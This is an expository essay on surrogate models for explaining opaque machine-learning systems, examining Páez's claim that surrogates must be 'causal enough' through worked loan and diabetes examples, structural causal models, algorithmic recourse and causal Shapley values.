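# Surrogate causal models for explaining opaque systems: how much causal detail is enough for different stakeholders

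## What are surrogate models and causal models?

A surrogate model is a simpler model that stands in for a complicated one, so that people can reason about the complicated one without following its workings. Some surrogates are meant to save computing time, and others are meant to explain. For example, a loan officer, doctor or regulator who can't understand a machine-learning system can study a short list of rules that behaves much like the system does. A causal model describes which quantities determine which others, precisely enough to work out what would happen if somebody changed one of them.

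People who ask for an explanation often want to know what would happen if something were different, and a surrogate that copies a system's outputs well may still get that wrong. The philosopher Andrés Páez has proposed that a surrogate should be "causal enough" for the person who uses it. How much causal detail different users need is an open question. It draws on the philosophy of opaque computation and the mathematics of causation, which have separate vocabularies.

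### Opacity

A system is opaque when its user cannot follow how it turns inputs into outputs. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) distinguishes functions too complicated for any human to understand from functions that a company keeps secret. Publishing a function would solve only the second problem. Her main example of a secret function is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again after release.

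A neural network is a long chain of weighted sums, each passed through a simple threshold-like function. Anyone who has the file can read every weight and check any single multiplication by hand, but that does not tell them why a particular applicant's data led to a particular verdict. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Creel explains that the information that produces the output is all present, but not in the form of reasons that a human could understand as an explanation. She distinguishes knowing which algorithm a program carries out, how the code carries it out, and what happened in a particular run on particular hardware and data. A person may know any one of these without knowing the others.

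Computer simulations can be opaque too. Doboszewski and Elder (2026) recount in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* that Paul Humphreys introduced the idea of epistemic opacity to philosophy with simulations in mind. He argued that most of the steps between a simulation's first and last states are not open to inspection. Climate models, for example, are assembled over years from sub-models of oceans, ice, clouds and vegetation. Modellers hold these together with what Creel, following earlier work on climate models, calls kludges, which are local fixes that make the program run but have no theoretical motivation. Even when nothing is kept secret, the people who wrote the model may be unable to say why it works where it does.

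In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) distinguish prediction opacity (not knowing which patterns in the world the finished network encodes) from learning opacity (not understanding how its weights evolved during training). They argue that even designers with full access to the training process may not understand it, and that some of this opacity may be irreducible. A surrogate of the finished network addresses only prediction opacity.

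Doboszewski and Elder argue that opacity often need not matter if a system works, since scientists can establish that an opaque method is reliable by checking its results against independent methods. They seem right about trust, but a track record only shows how often a system is correct. A borrower refused by a bank can't use it to find out what the refusal depended on.

### Surrogates and fidelity

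Call the opaque system f and the surrogate M. The system f is the surrogate's target. Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, states the aim as

M(x) ≈ f(x),

meaning that for an input x the two should return the same output, or nearly the same. He stresses an oddity in this arrangement. A simple model in science, such as the Lotka–Volterra model in population ecology, has some part of the world as its target. The target of M is another model, and most machine-learning models exist to pick up useful correlations rather than to describe causes.

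Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues (2023) note in *DeforestVis* that building M requires only the inputs and predictions of the target f, not access to its internals.

A global surrogate covers the target's behaviour over its whole range of inputs. Common forms are rule lists (if-then statements read from the top), sparse decision trees (a few yes-or-no questions that lead to a verdict) and linear models (a weighted sum of a handful of features). A local explanation covers a single output. LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods, estimate how much each feature contributed to one prediction. A counterfactual probe searches for a small change to the input that would have changed the output. Páez thinks global surrogates serve lay users better, largely because repeating the sampling or trivially transforming the input can produce a different local explanation of the same prediction.

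*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) presents an algorithm for extracting a decision tree from an opaque model. The paper applies it to, among other models, a random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees that vote. This forest classified patients as having a high or low risk of type II diabetes, using 384 features drawn from diagnosis codes, prescriptions and demographics.

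1. It estimates from existing records how the patients' features are distributed.
2. It begins with a tree of a single leaf, which gives every patient the same label.
3. To split a leaf, it generates artificial patients who would land in that leaf, runs the forest on each of them, and takes the forest's verdicts as the labels.
4. Among all questions of the form "is feature i at most t?", it picks the one that best separates the forest's high-risk verdicts from its low-risk ones.
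5. It repeats this, each time on the leaf where a split gains most, until the tree reaches a set size.

The measure in step 4 is Gini impurity, 1 − Σ p², where each p is the share of one verdict among the cases in a leaf. It is zero when all the verdicts agree. The algorithm also weights each leaf by how many patients would reach it, so a split that separates the verdicts well in a very small group counts for little.

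Fidelity is then a matter of counting. On n cases that the algorithm did not use for training, it is the share on which tree T and target f agree:

fidelity = (number of cases where T(x) = f(x)) / n.

For two-way classifications such as high and low risk, Bastani and colleagues report F1, a related score that also runs from 0 to 1 but balances false alarms against misses. Their tree scored 0.957 when the target was a random forest for breast cancer, compared with 0.945 for CART, a standard tree-learning method. Their tree scored only 0.842 when the target was a neural network for prostate cancer.

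None of these figures measures whether the tree's predictions about the patients are correct. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) scores extracted rules by fidelity rather than accuracy because the rules are meant to mimic the classifier. The diabetes forest had an F1 score of just 0.24 when predicting risk, so a tree that copied it perfectly would have perfect fidelity but still predict diabetes risk poorly.

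Larger surrogate trees usually copy the target model more accurately but are harder to read. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues mention surrogate trees for image-recognition networks that have hundreds of levels, too many for a reader to follow. The same target model can also produce different trees. When Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same forest and compared them in pairs, an average of 52% of corresponding nodes matched with 2,000 samples per split, and 67% with 20,000.

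One branch of the diabetes tree returned "low risk" for patients over 50 with high cholesterol if their records showed any of several diagnoses, including a fungal nail infection. The tree matched the forest, which made the same connection, and the pattern was present in the data. A physician told the researchers that these diagnoses have no known relationship with diabetes risk, and suggested that patients with such a diagnosis had at least seen a doctor in the past year, who may have recommended ways to reduce their risk. A fidelity score cannot detect that the infection itself does not prevent diabetes, and stating the problem precisely requires a causal model.

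### Structural causal models

The standard tool can be learned from a loan. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a bank that looks at two features of an applicant, annual salary S and bank balance B, both in dollars. People in this example save 30% of their salary, and other things affect their savings too (an inheritance, say, or a medical bill). Put all of those other things into one quantity, U. Then

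B := 0.3S + U,

and the bank's model approves the loan when

S + 5B ≥ 225,000.

The approval rule is too simple to need a surrogate, but it stands in for an opaque rule so that readers can check every answer by arithmetic.

These equations form a structural causal model, which is a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of its direct causes and an unobserved remainder. Salary has no cause inside this model, so its equation contains only its own remainder. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) explains that the symbol is ":=" rather than "=" because the assignment runs one way. An ordinary equation could be rearranged to give S in terms of B, but savings come out of salary, not the reverse.

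The causal graph is a picture of the same model, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Here, arrows run from salary to balance, from salary to the decision, and from balance to the decision. Salary therefore affects the decision both directly and through balance.

Suppose an applicant has a salary of 75,000 and a balance of 25,000. Thirty per cent of the salary is 22,500, so U must be 2,500. The score is 75,000 + 5 × 25,000 = 200,000, and the bank refuses the application.

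An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside. It replaces the variable's equation with the chosen value and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the graph, it removes the arrows that point into the variable. Suppose a relative pays 3,000 into the applicant's account. This intervention, usually written do(B := 28,000), raises the balance to 28,000 and the score to 215,000, while the salary stays at 75,000.

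A loan officer who sees a balance of 28,000 in the files has evidence of a high salary, because high salaries are one cause of high balances. If the deposit produced that balance, it is not evidence of a high salary, because the deposit broke the link between the balance and its usual causes. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen illustrate this difference between observing and intervening with two genes whose activity correlates equally strongly with some trait. Both genes predict the trait equally well as long as nobody intervenes. Switching off one gene reduces the trait because that gene is a cause of it, but switching off the other does nothing, because a common cause affects both that gene and the trait.

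A counterfactual states what would have happened in a particular case had something been different, such as what this applicant's score would have been with a salary of 80,000. The first step in calculating it is to recover the unobserved part from what actually happened, which gives U = 2,500. The second is to set the salary to 80,000. The third is to recompute everything downstream, so the balance becomes 24,000 + 2,500 = 26,500 and the score becomes 212,500, still a refusal. Leaving the balance at 25,000 would have given a score of 205,000, which omits the extra savings. That shortcut is common; *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) notes that counterfactual explanations usually treat features as inputs that can be set independently.

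The first step distinguishes a counterfactual from a plain intervention. If we know nothing about an applicant, a salary of 80,000 implies a balance of 24,000 plus an unknown U, so a range of scores is possible. For this applicant, the records fix U, so only one score is possible.

That precision requires knowing the equations, being able to work back from the observed values to the unobserved ones, and (in the simplest treatment, which Karimi and colleagues adopt) assuming that no hidden factor drives several variables at once. If some unrecorded circumstance raised both salaries and savings, the 0.3 estimated from bank records would mix its influence with that of salary. Nobody can observe the counterfactual outcome itself, either. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen acknowledge that some scholars consider counterfactuals unscientific for that reason, though people reason with them from early childhood.

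### Right outputs, wrong answers about change

Suppose every applicant in the bank's past records happened to have U = 2,500. An analyst who cannot see the bank's rule trains a surrogate on those records and gets a tree with one split, which approves applicants whose balance is at least 28,000.

This surrogate has perfect fidelity on the records. With U fixed at 2,500, a balance of 28,000 always goes with a salary of 85,000, which gives a score of exactly 225,000. Everyone above that balance therefore got a loan, and no one below it did. But the surrogate approves the applicant whose relative deposits 3,000, while the bank's rule gives a score of 215,000 and a refusal. The records included nobody with a balance of 28,000 and a salary of 75,000, so testing the tree on them could not have exposed this error.

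A tree that approves applicants with a salary of at least 85,000 would fit the same records equally well. Under that tree, a deposit could never change the decision, although under the bank's rule a deposit of 10,000 would raise the refused applicant's score to 250,000. Both surrogates match every record, yet they disagree about the effect of deposits, and both are wrong about it. In real data, U would vary and neither tree would match every case, but strong correlations among features could still easily lead to the same mistake.

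A surrogate model can depend on a variable that the original model does not use. Rudin argues that this may have happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores. Race mattered in the linear model even after allowing for age and criminal history, so ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in her datasets and that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, so a linear model might depend on race even if COMPAS does not. She calls this entirely possible rather than proven, and outsiders can hardly establish more because COMPAS is proprietary.

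Rudin also writes that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model. That holds if "completely" covers every possible input, but fidelity scores come from samples. The balance tree shows how a surrogate can agree with its target on the whole sample while computing something else. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) calls agreement in predictions "external fidelity" and warns that it does not guarantee "internal fidelity", a match in how the two models reach those predictions.

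Better sampling can fix part of this. An analyst who can query the bank's model freely, as Bastani and colleagues query their forest, can submit an invented applicant with a salary of 75,000 and a balance of 28,000, see the refusal, and discard the balance tree. With enough such queries she could recover the approval rule. She would still not have the 0.3, which describes how people save and is not in the bank's software, so she could not work out how a higher salary would change the applicant's balance.

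## What does it mean for a surrogate to be "causal enough"?

An analyst might build a surrogate that recovers the bank's approval rule but not how applicants save. Whether that surrogate is causal enough depends on its purpose. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez argues that the purpose is understanding, and he wants researchers to stop promising "explainable AI" (XAI) and aim for understandable AI. The chapter, first posted as a preprint in March 2024, appears in *Philosophy of Science for Machine Learning* (2026), edited by Juan Durán and Giorgia Pozzi.

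Near the end of the chapter, Páez writes that a surrogate must be causal enough "for a user to understand how the parts are interconnected and interdependent", and that context determines how deep its causal knowledge should go. He does not define "causal enough" further, so readers have to infer its meaning from the preceding argument.

### Understanding as the ability to answer what-if questions

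The argument starts from the difference between knowing and understanding, which Páez illustrates with an example from the philosopher Henk de Regt. A student who says the planet is warming because of rising CO2 knows the cause. She understands the warming only if she also grasps how rising CO2 causes it, which requires some model of the climate that includes the greenhouse effect. Other philosophers Páez quotes describe understanding as a grasp of how the parts of a thing relate to one another and to the whole. Stephen Grimm's example is the New York subway. This is usually called objectual understanding, because its object is a whole system rather than a single fact.

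"Grasp" is a vague word, and earlier philosophers of science often dismissed understanding as a private feeling. Páez makes understanding observable by asking what a person can do. He takes the idea mainly from Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski's inferential account, in which someone understands a thing if she can tell what would have happened had things been different, what would happen if certain things changed, and how to bring about a change she wants. Correct answers are the evidence of understanding, so an examiner doesn't have to guess at anyone's mental picture of a system. Páez also counts repairing a system, profiting from it and gaming it as signs of understanding. By this standard, an applicant who learns to get past a bank's model without becoming more creditworthy has understood something about the model.

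The standard for success also varies. De Regt points out that in the seventeenth century people found only a mechanics of bodies in contact intelligible, while in the eighteenth, after Newton's success, action at a distance was the paradigm of intelligibility. Páez concludes that understanding has no single benchmark, and the later appeal to context is based on this conclusion.

Surrogates fit the inferential account well. A reader of a sparse decision tree can see what would have led to a different verdict by following a different branch. A reader of a rule list can do the same, but has to combine several rules. Páez counts both designing a surrogate and using it correctly as evidence that a person understands the target. The degree of understanding depends on how many of the displayed connections the person grasps.

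### Why single counterfactuals fall short

Páez thinks counterfactual explanations fail as a tool for understanding. They would seem the obvious choice if what-if inferences are the mark of understanding, since they are already what-if statements. The standard format, due to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, gives the variable values that led a system to return a certain score, and the different values that would have led it to return another score if all other variables had stayed constant.

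The refused borrower, who earns 75,000 and whose score fell 25,000 short, shows what goes wrong. With her balance held at 25,000, the condition for approval is

S + 5 × 25,000 ≥ 225,000, so S ≥ 100,000.

The bank could therefore tell her, truthfully, that it would have approved her with a salary of 100,000 and the same balance. But her balance would rise with her salary. Once it does, the condition is

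S + 5 × (0.3S + 2,500) ≥ 225,000, so S ≥ 85,000.

A raise of 10,000 would have been enough, but she would look for 25,000 if she followed the counterfactual explanation. Páez argues that such a statement shows people how to change an output but not why it changes, because it leaves out how the features connect with each other and with the prediction. Wachter et al. wanted explanations that help people act rather than merely understand, but in this case the lack of understanding makes acting harder.

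Páez also objects that counterfactual explanations are as unstable as other local explanations, and that they depend on a measure of how close two cases are, which nobody has a principled way to choose. He cites user studies in which counterfactuals alone did not help people predict a system's advice. His deepest objection is that a genuine counterfactual needs a space of possibilities, and only laws with background conditions or a fully specified causal model can define one. Citing Sander Beckers, he notes that specifying such a model includes knowing which factors cannot change.

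Some of these objections also apply to surrogate trees. If a tree splits on salary first and balance second, the borrower can trace the branch for a higher salary, but the tree does not show that a higher salary would also raise her balance, so she will repeat the error in the counterfactual explanation. In his paper on toy surrogate models, Páez replies in effect that a tree supplies general rules, whereas a counterfactual explanation supplies one isolated case. General rules are an advantage because they cover cases the borrower has not yet thought of, but they do not supply the missing dependence between the inputs. An ordinary tree therefore needs something added to meet the standard by which Páez rejects its rivals.

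The remaining step concerns the availability of causal models. In their work on recourse, Karimi and colleagues argue that changing an unfavourable decision takes causal knowledge, but they admit that the underlying causal model is rarely known in practice. Páez infers that people seeking recourse need simpler surrogates that are not strictly true, and that these need only be causal enough. The first claim is fair, but the second doesn't follow from it, because a shortage of complete causal models shows only that people must manage with less. It leaves open whether any particular simpler model will serve them.

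### Two ends of a scale

For Páez, how complex a surrogate should be depends on the stakeholders' explanatory requirements, but he describes only the extremes. In science, he expects a highly detailed map of causal relationships based on solid background knowledge. Other contexts might need only sparse decision trees with very few variables "and a higher tolerance for spurious correlations". He notes that IEEE P7001, a technical standard for transparency, likewise makes transparency depend on what its audience already knows.

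For the scientific end he cites the philosopher Emily Sullivan. Knoks and Raleigh, in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, explain that Sullivan asks whether opaque networks can help people understand the world, rather than the networks themselves. She argues that opacity does not prevent this and that understanding depends on evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. A network that detects melanoma can therefore improve someone's understanding of how moles are classified, while one that sorts faces by sexual orientation gives no understanding of how orientation relates to appearance. On this view, a causal map for scientists gets its authority from research outside the network.

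The description of the other extreme combines having few variables with containing spurious correlations, which should be treated separately. A surrogate with few variables leaves information out. For example, a diabetes tree that uses five of the 384 features in the patients' records gives its reader no information about the other 379, and she may know that. A spurious correlation is an error, at least when the reader interprets the tree causally. The branch that connects a fungal nail infection with low risk then gives her a false belief about how to stay healthy. Having busy or inexpert users is a good reason to leave things out but a poor reason to leave errors in, because inexpert readers are the least able to spot them.

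"Context" is also ambiguous. It could mean what a user needs to find out or how much she can take in, and one may call for more detail while the other calls for less. A patient deciding whether to stop taking a drug needs to know one dependence exactly, but may be unwilling to work through a large diagram. An auditor could read the large diagram but may only need to know whether one forbidden feature has any influence. It isn't obvious where either of them belongs on a single scale from simple to detailed.

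Páez asks what form causal relations should take in a surrogate so that lay users can follow them, and how precise and comprehensive those relations should be, but he answers neither question. He writes that specifying the exact shape of such models is a very difficult challenge beyond the scope of the chapter, although causal machine learning "might provide better paths". He sets no error threshold and gives no procedure for determining whether a surrogate is causal enough.

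### From "true enough" to "causal enough"

"Causal enough" adapts the philosopher Catherine Elgin's phrase "true enough". She argues that science depends on idealized models that are literally false, such as models of gases whose molecules never collide, and that these "felicitous falsehoods" are not defective for being false. They only have to be true enough. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, quotes her account of how a model can qualify. It may be approximately true, or it may depart from the truth only in irrelevant respects or only in cases that nobody cares about. The same model can be true enough for one purpose and not for another.

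His own illustration in that paper is a subway map. The example suits his purpose because the map is easier to read when it distorts the distances between stations and the position of the tunnels. To be useful, though, it must still show the right lines, stations and intersections. A passenger who uses the map to estimate how long a walk will take may be badly wrong because she has misused it, but the map itself is at fault if she tries to change trains where it wrongly shows two lines meeting.

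In a 2019 paper, Páez required a surrogate to fit the opaque model accurately and reliably, give sufficient information about its own limitations, and be comprehensible to its intended users. The paper treated causes mainly as one of several sources of understanding. Páez observed that people learn how a thing works by changing one part and watching what happens, and also from analogies, examples and diagrams.

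The paper on toy models, from 2024, is more exact. Páez sets two conditions for a person to have objectual understanding of an opaque model:

1. She recognises the model's main features and how they map onto its outputs.
2. She can match those features, and the mapping, to things and processes in the real world, with the help of everyday or expert theories.

He also sets two conditions, neither about causation, for the surrogate meant to help her. It must approximate the target's performance reasonably well, and user studies must show that people can interpret it.

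His example is the tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from the diabetes forest. He thinks patients could benefit most from it, because they can see that lower cholesterol combined with less smoking affects whether the forest classifies them as high or low risk, and can change their habits. Later in the paper, he concedes that toy surrogates "by themselves do not provide the missing causal information". They provide correlations that somebody can go on to investigate. The causal information comes from the theoretical knowledge a person brings to the tree.

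This concession weakens the example, because a patient must already know that smoking is harmful to read the tree sensibly. From the tree alone, the patient would have as much reason to want a nail infection as to avoid smoking.

In one respect, "causal enough" is clearly a stricter standard than "true enough". In the chapter, the surrogate itself must display causal knowledge, whereas in the paper on toy models, the user supplied it. The loan example shows why this matters. Suppose the bank publishes its approval rule, S + 5B ≥ 225,000. The rule describes the software with perfect fidelity, and most people could learn to apply it. If user studies go well, it meets both of the 2024 conditions, but it still leads the borrower to think that she needs a raise of 25,000.

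Now suppose a consumer group publishes the same rule with a note that people save about 25% of any extra salary. The true figure is 30%. A borrower who relies on the note will calculate that each extra dollar of salary adds 1 + 5 × 0.25 = 2.25 points to her score, so she needs a raise of about $11,100. She actually needs only $10,000, so the raise she calculated would still get her the loan. For her question, the rule with the false causal note is much better than the rule alone, which contains nothing false. A surrogate can therefore describe the software accurately without being causal enough for the person being scored, and it can be causal enough even if some of its figures are wrong.

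For lay users, however, the extra requirement may disappear. In the chapter, Páez allows them sparse trees that tolerate spurious correlations, and these sound like the trees that he himself says do not supply causal information. Both texts date from 2024, so they may differ in emphasis rather than show a change of mind. Still, "causal enough" adds something only if some readable, high-fidelity trees are not causal enough, and he does not say which.

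### Does understanding require truth?

Both phrases reflect a dispute about factivity, the requirement that an explanation, or whatever one uses to understand something, must be true. Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher defend the strict view. In a 2021 paper that Páez quotes at length and sets out to refute, they argue that neural networks are explainable in the ordinary scientific sense. Their "indefeasibility thesis" is that making an explanation more complex never stops it from being an explanation, though it may make it worse.

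They apply this to Carl Hempel's deductive-nomological model, in which one explains an event by deducing a statement of it from general laws and particular conditions. To explain why a network classified an image as a cat, one would list every weight and connection, the image's numerical values, and the rule that the network picks the most probable class, then deduce the classification from them. Nobody could learn anything useful from reading the list, but the deduction is valid and its premises are true. Erasmus and his co-authors make parallel claims for Hempel's statistical model and for two accounts in which explanations cite causal processes or mechanisms.

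Páez replies that the thesis is either trivial or false. It is trivial if an "explanation" is just whatever states produced the output, known or unknown. It is false if it means that somebody can always state a true account of them. He gives several reasons:

- Inputs pass through so many nonlinear transformations that nobody can interpret the weights in terms of the original features.
- Many different settings of the weights give equivalent models, so nobody can verify which setting produced the output.
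- Hempel's laws have to be general, and a list of weights is a collection of particular facts about one artefact.

He adds that networks are not causal structures in the first place, which would rule out the two causal accounts.

The argument from equivalent settings is the weakest of these. It relies on a result about whether training data can single out one set of weights, but an engineer who has the trained network can read the weights directly. An outsider can't, but the obstacle is secrecy rather than complexity. The argument from generality is sounder, though it counts only against Hempel's models, which Páez himself says philosophers now regard as outdated. Erasmus et al. can agree that the weights are uninterpretable, since they claimed only that the list is an explanation, not that it is a good one. So a true and complete account of a network's calculation does seem to exist, at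 least for anyone who has the weights. Páez could accept this with little damage to his position, because if such an account is available and helps almost nobody, people who ask for an explanation must want something besides truth.

Philosophers who tie understanding itself to truth pose a harder challenge. Kareem Khalifa takes understanding to be knowledge of explanations. Páez groups him with Jonathan Kvanvig and others as "quasi-factivists", who accept some idealization but want a model to be mostly truthful. Kvanvig says idealized models provide understanding only "in an honorific sense". Writers on AI raise the same worry. Knoks and Raleigh report that Durán compares typical after-the-fact explanations of networks to Ptolemy's account of why planets appear to move backwards, which fit the motion without providing knowledge of it. Babic and colleagues, writing about medicine, call what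 such explanations produce "ersatz understanding".

Two examples are central to the debate over whether understanding requires truth. Duncan Pritchard imagines a man who believes that vandals burned down his house when the cause was faulty wiring. The man clearly doesn't understand why it burned down, so understanding why something happened seems to require truth. Páez responds with the example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to investigate a collapsed bridge. Newton's theory is strictly false, but it would be absurd to conclude that she can't understand the collapse.

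The inferential account explains both verdicts. The homeowner will wrongly infer that a better lock would have saved the house. The engineer will infer that thicker steel would have held, and she is right to within any margin that matters for a bridge. The verdicts differ because only her what-if answer is correct. Her theory doesn't have to be true, as long as her conclusions about what the collapse depended on are true or very nearly true.

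Páez resists this last step. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, whose test he uses, are committed to factivity, understandably, since someone who keeps drawing false what-if conclusions about a system does not understand it. Páez keeps their test but rejects factivity for two reasons. He argues that many counterfactuals are impossible to verify, and that people accept them only as consequences of a theory or causal model that nobody can absolutely confirm. He also prefers De Regt's criteria, which require a theory to be intelligible and the inferences from it to be empirically adequate and internally consistent, but do not require truth.

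The first reason rests on confusing truth with certainty. A claim about what would have happened can be wrong even if no one can prove what would have happened. Such claims are also relatively easy to check for opaque systems, because anyone with access can submit an altered application and see what the system returns.

The balance tree and the salary tree from the bank's old records are a problem for the second reason. They are intelligible, consistent and in agreement with every record, but both are wrong about the effect of a deposit. Empirical adequacy does not secure correct what-if answers if it means only agreement with the records. If it also covers cases outside the records, such as the deposit, it already requires the answers about those cases to be true.

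In the paper on toy models, Páez also says that many different surrogates can be equally accurate because there is no known ground truth for them to match. That is fair if surrogates are judged only by how often they predict correctly. But for questions about what the bank would do with a given application, the bank's own model is the ground truth.

A more defensible version of Páez's position separates the surrogate from the inferences people draw with it. The surrogate may omit variables, round its figures and compute its outputs very differently from its target, as long as the answers its user needs are accurate enough for her purpose. This fits Elgin's phrase "true enough", which describes a model that does not mislead people for the purpose at hand. It also brings Páez closer to the moderate factivists he mentions in 2019, who require only the central propositions to be true. For a causal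 surrogate, those would be the propositions about what depends on what.

Even so, it is harder to apply to opaque systems than to bridges. Knoks and Raleigh agree with Páez that nothing in principle prevents a simplified model from giving some genuine understanding of a network. But they point out that someone who simplifies a physical or economic process knows what she is leaving out and can judge whether it matters, just as the designer of a subway map knows the real tunnels. Nobody has a comparable view of how a network transforms its inputs, so it is hard to tell when a feature that the surrogate ignores will become important.

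Requiring correct answers also doesn't settle which questions the surrogate should answer. If a patient asks how adding a nail infection to her record would change the forest's prediction, the diabetes tree may well give the right answer, because the forest does respond to that diagnosis. But if she asks how her risk of diabetes would change, the same branch of the tree misleads her.

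## Causes of what: the system's output or events in the world?

One of the patient's questions is about how the forest's output depends on her record, and the other is about how her health depends on what happens to her. A causal surrogate could represent either relationship.

*Causality in Explainable AI* (2026), by CHAI, a research hub on causality in healthcare AI, tells clinicians that explanations of medical AI systems typically explain "the model, not the world". Some researchers fear that clinicians will mistake the reason a system classified a patient as ill for a cause of the illness. CHAI expects clinicians to handle this risk once they know about it.

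A model can predict well without showing what causes events in the world. Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* that ordinary data nearly always contain common causes that nobody has adjusted for, so a model trained on such data will not reflect real causal relations. They say this applies even to simple regressions that anyone can read, so making a surrogate readable doesn't help either. The philosopher Stefan Buijsman argues in *Causal Scientific Explanations from Machine Learning* that standard predictive models cannot support the causal inferences that purpose-built ones can, although he sees promise in new methods for extracting structural equations from them.

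### From predictions to people's lives

In his discussion of mechanical explanations, Páez writes that one might want the cause of a specific prediction, whether or not the features behind it have any causal connection with the real phenomenon, or might instead use machine learning to look for causes of the phenomenon itself. He limits that discussion to predictions.

By the end of the chapter, he has moved on to objecting that local methods give no grasp of the causal and logical relationships among the inputs. He then turns to recourse and takes up Karimi and colleagues' complaint that counterfactual methods ignore the causal relationships "governing the world in which actions will be performed". The sentence about being "causal enough" comes in the next paragraph.

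So when he asks for a surrogate that shows how "the parts" depend on one another, the parts could be steps in the bank's calculation or circumstances in the borrower's life. His two examples don't settle which he means, because they differ in subject as well as in detail. The detailed causal map for scientists describes the world, whereas the sparse decision tree summarises how a model behaves.

Páez mentions in a footnote to the chapter that Sullivan and Kasirzadeh think it is ethically better to help people understand an automated decision than to tell them how to reverse it. Anyone who agrees may care more about the bank's software than about how people save.

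### Recourse depends on both

Advice that treats salary and balance as independent tells the refused borrower to earn 100,000, although 85,000 would do once her balance followed her salary. Such advice could also name a balance. With her salary held at 75,000, the condition for approval is

75,000 + 5B ≥ 225,000, so B ≥ 30,000.

Karimi and colleagues give the same figures. They write the bank's rule as the sign of S + 5B − 225,000, which is zero at a salary (S) of $85,000 and a balance (B) of $28,000, so a borrower might need slightly more than these amounts to be approved.

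The advice about the balance is correct. A deposit of 5,000 gets her the loan, because her salary doesn't depend on her balance. The advice about the salary sets a higher target than she needs. If she earned 100,000, her balance would also rise, to 32,500, which would bring her score to 262,500. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, following a counterfactual explanation is certain to produce the features it specifies only if no other feature depends on the ones a person changes.

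In other cases the advice could fail outright. They imagine rice growers who learn that a higher paddy would improve their predicted yield. If the temperature drops by about 1 °C for every 100 metres of altitude, moving uphill may leave the prediction unchanged.

Their general definition treats recourse as the cheapest intervention that changes the decision:

choose A to minimise cost(A; x), subject to h(x_A) ≠ h(x).

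Here x stands for the person's present features, h for the system's decision rule, and A for a set of interventions. The usual three-step counterfactual calculation gives x_A, the features she would have after those interventions. Two side conditions exclude impossible actions, such as becoming younger, and unrealistic results.

The rule h describes the bank's software, and the step from A to x_A describes what happens in the borrower's life. A surrogate meant for the borrower has to include both. The approval rule alone gave the wrong figure for the raise she needs, and even an excellent account of how people save would give a wrong figure if it were combined with the wrong approval rule.

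Knowledge of the world also affects what counts as an available action. A borrower can't set her credit score directly, but it changes when her salary or savings change. Other actions add to a variable without replacing its equation. For example, a borrower who receives a gift from a relative can keep saving. If a raise to 80,000 brings her balance to 26,500, an additional gift of 2,500 is enough for approval. A calculation that ignored the extra savings would put the required gift at 4,000.

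Karimi and colleagues tested their method on 50 people in a German credit dataset whom a model had classified as risky. They measured the effort of an action by how far it moved each feature relative to that feature's range. Standard counterfactual advice took 39% more effort on average than the least demanding intervention when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. For one 32-year-old man, the standard advice amounted to waiting six years, while the alternative was to wait one year and borrow $800 less.

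The causal advice predictably required less effort, since it was chosen as the feasible action requiring the least. The size of the difference is meaningful only if the causal model is right. The researchers fitted its equations by linear regression, and no borrower tried the advice.

### Two ways to share out a score

Researchers who work on feature attribution face the same choice. This family of methods includes SHAP, which uses Shapley values from game theory. To explain one applicant's score, SHAP starts from the average score and reveals her features one at a time, recording how much the expected score changes at each step. The size of each change depends on the order, so a feature's contribution is its average change over all possible orders. The contributions add up to the difference between her score and the average.

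This leaves open what to assume about the features not yet revealed. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows that inferring them from the features already known can give credit to an input that the program never uses. Suppose a program returns its first input and ignores its second. The two inputs are always equal, and they are 0 or 1 equally often, so the average output is ½. When both are 1, revealing the second input first raises the expected output from ½ to 1, because it is evidence about the first input. Revealing it last adds nothing. Its average contribution over the two orders is ¼, which is half the credit for the result.

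Their solution is to separate a person's true features from the numbers that somebody enters into the program. An intervention changes some entries and leaves the others distributed as they are across all cases. In symbols,

E[Y | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_rest)],

where Y is the output, X_T are the entries that one has set, and the average runs over the ordinary distribution of the remaining entries. The unused input now gets zero. To apply the formula, one needs to know only that the inputs cause the output, and nothing about how the features affect one another in the world. SHAP's inventors had used this calculation as an approximation to the inferential one, and Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was the right method in the first place.

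In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) also intervene but explicitly choose not to separate features from entries. When they set one feature, the others respond as they would in the world. They imagine a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone, and two days at 13 °C, one in autumn and one in winter. Intervening only on the entries gives both days the same explanation. Heskes and colleagues give the season some of the credit because it influences the temperature, and their explanations differ because 13 °C is cool for autumn but warm for winter.

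The loan example shows how much the two methods can differ. Karimi and colleagues simulate applicants whose salaries average 100,000 and whose remainders U average zero, so the average balance is 30,000 and the average score is 250,000. The refused borrower's score of 200,000 is 50,000 below the average.

| Contribution to her score | Interventions on the entries only (Janzing and colleagues) | Effects passed along the causal graph (Heskes and colleagues) |
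|---|---|---|
| Salary | −25,000 | −43,750 |
| Balance | −25,000 | −6,250 |
| Total | −50,000 | −50,000 |

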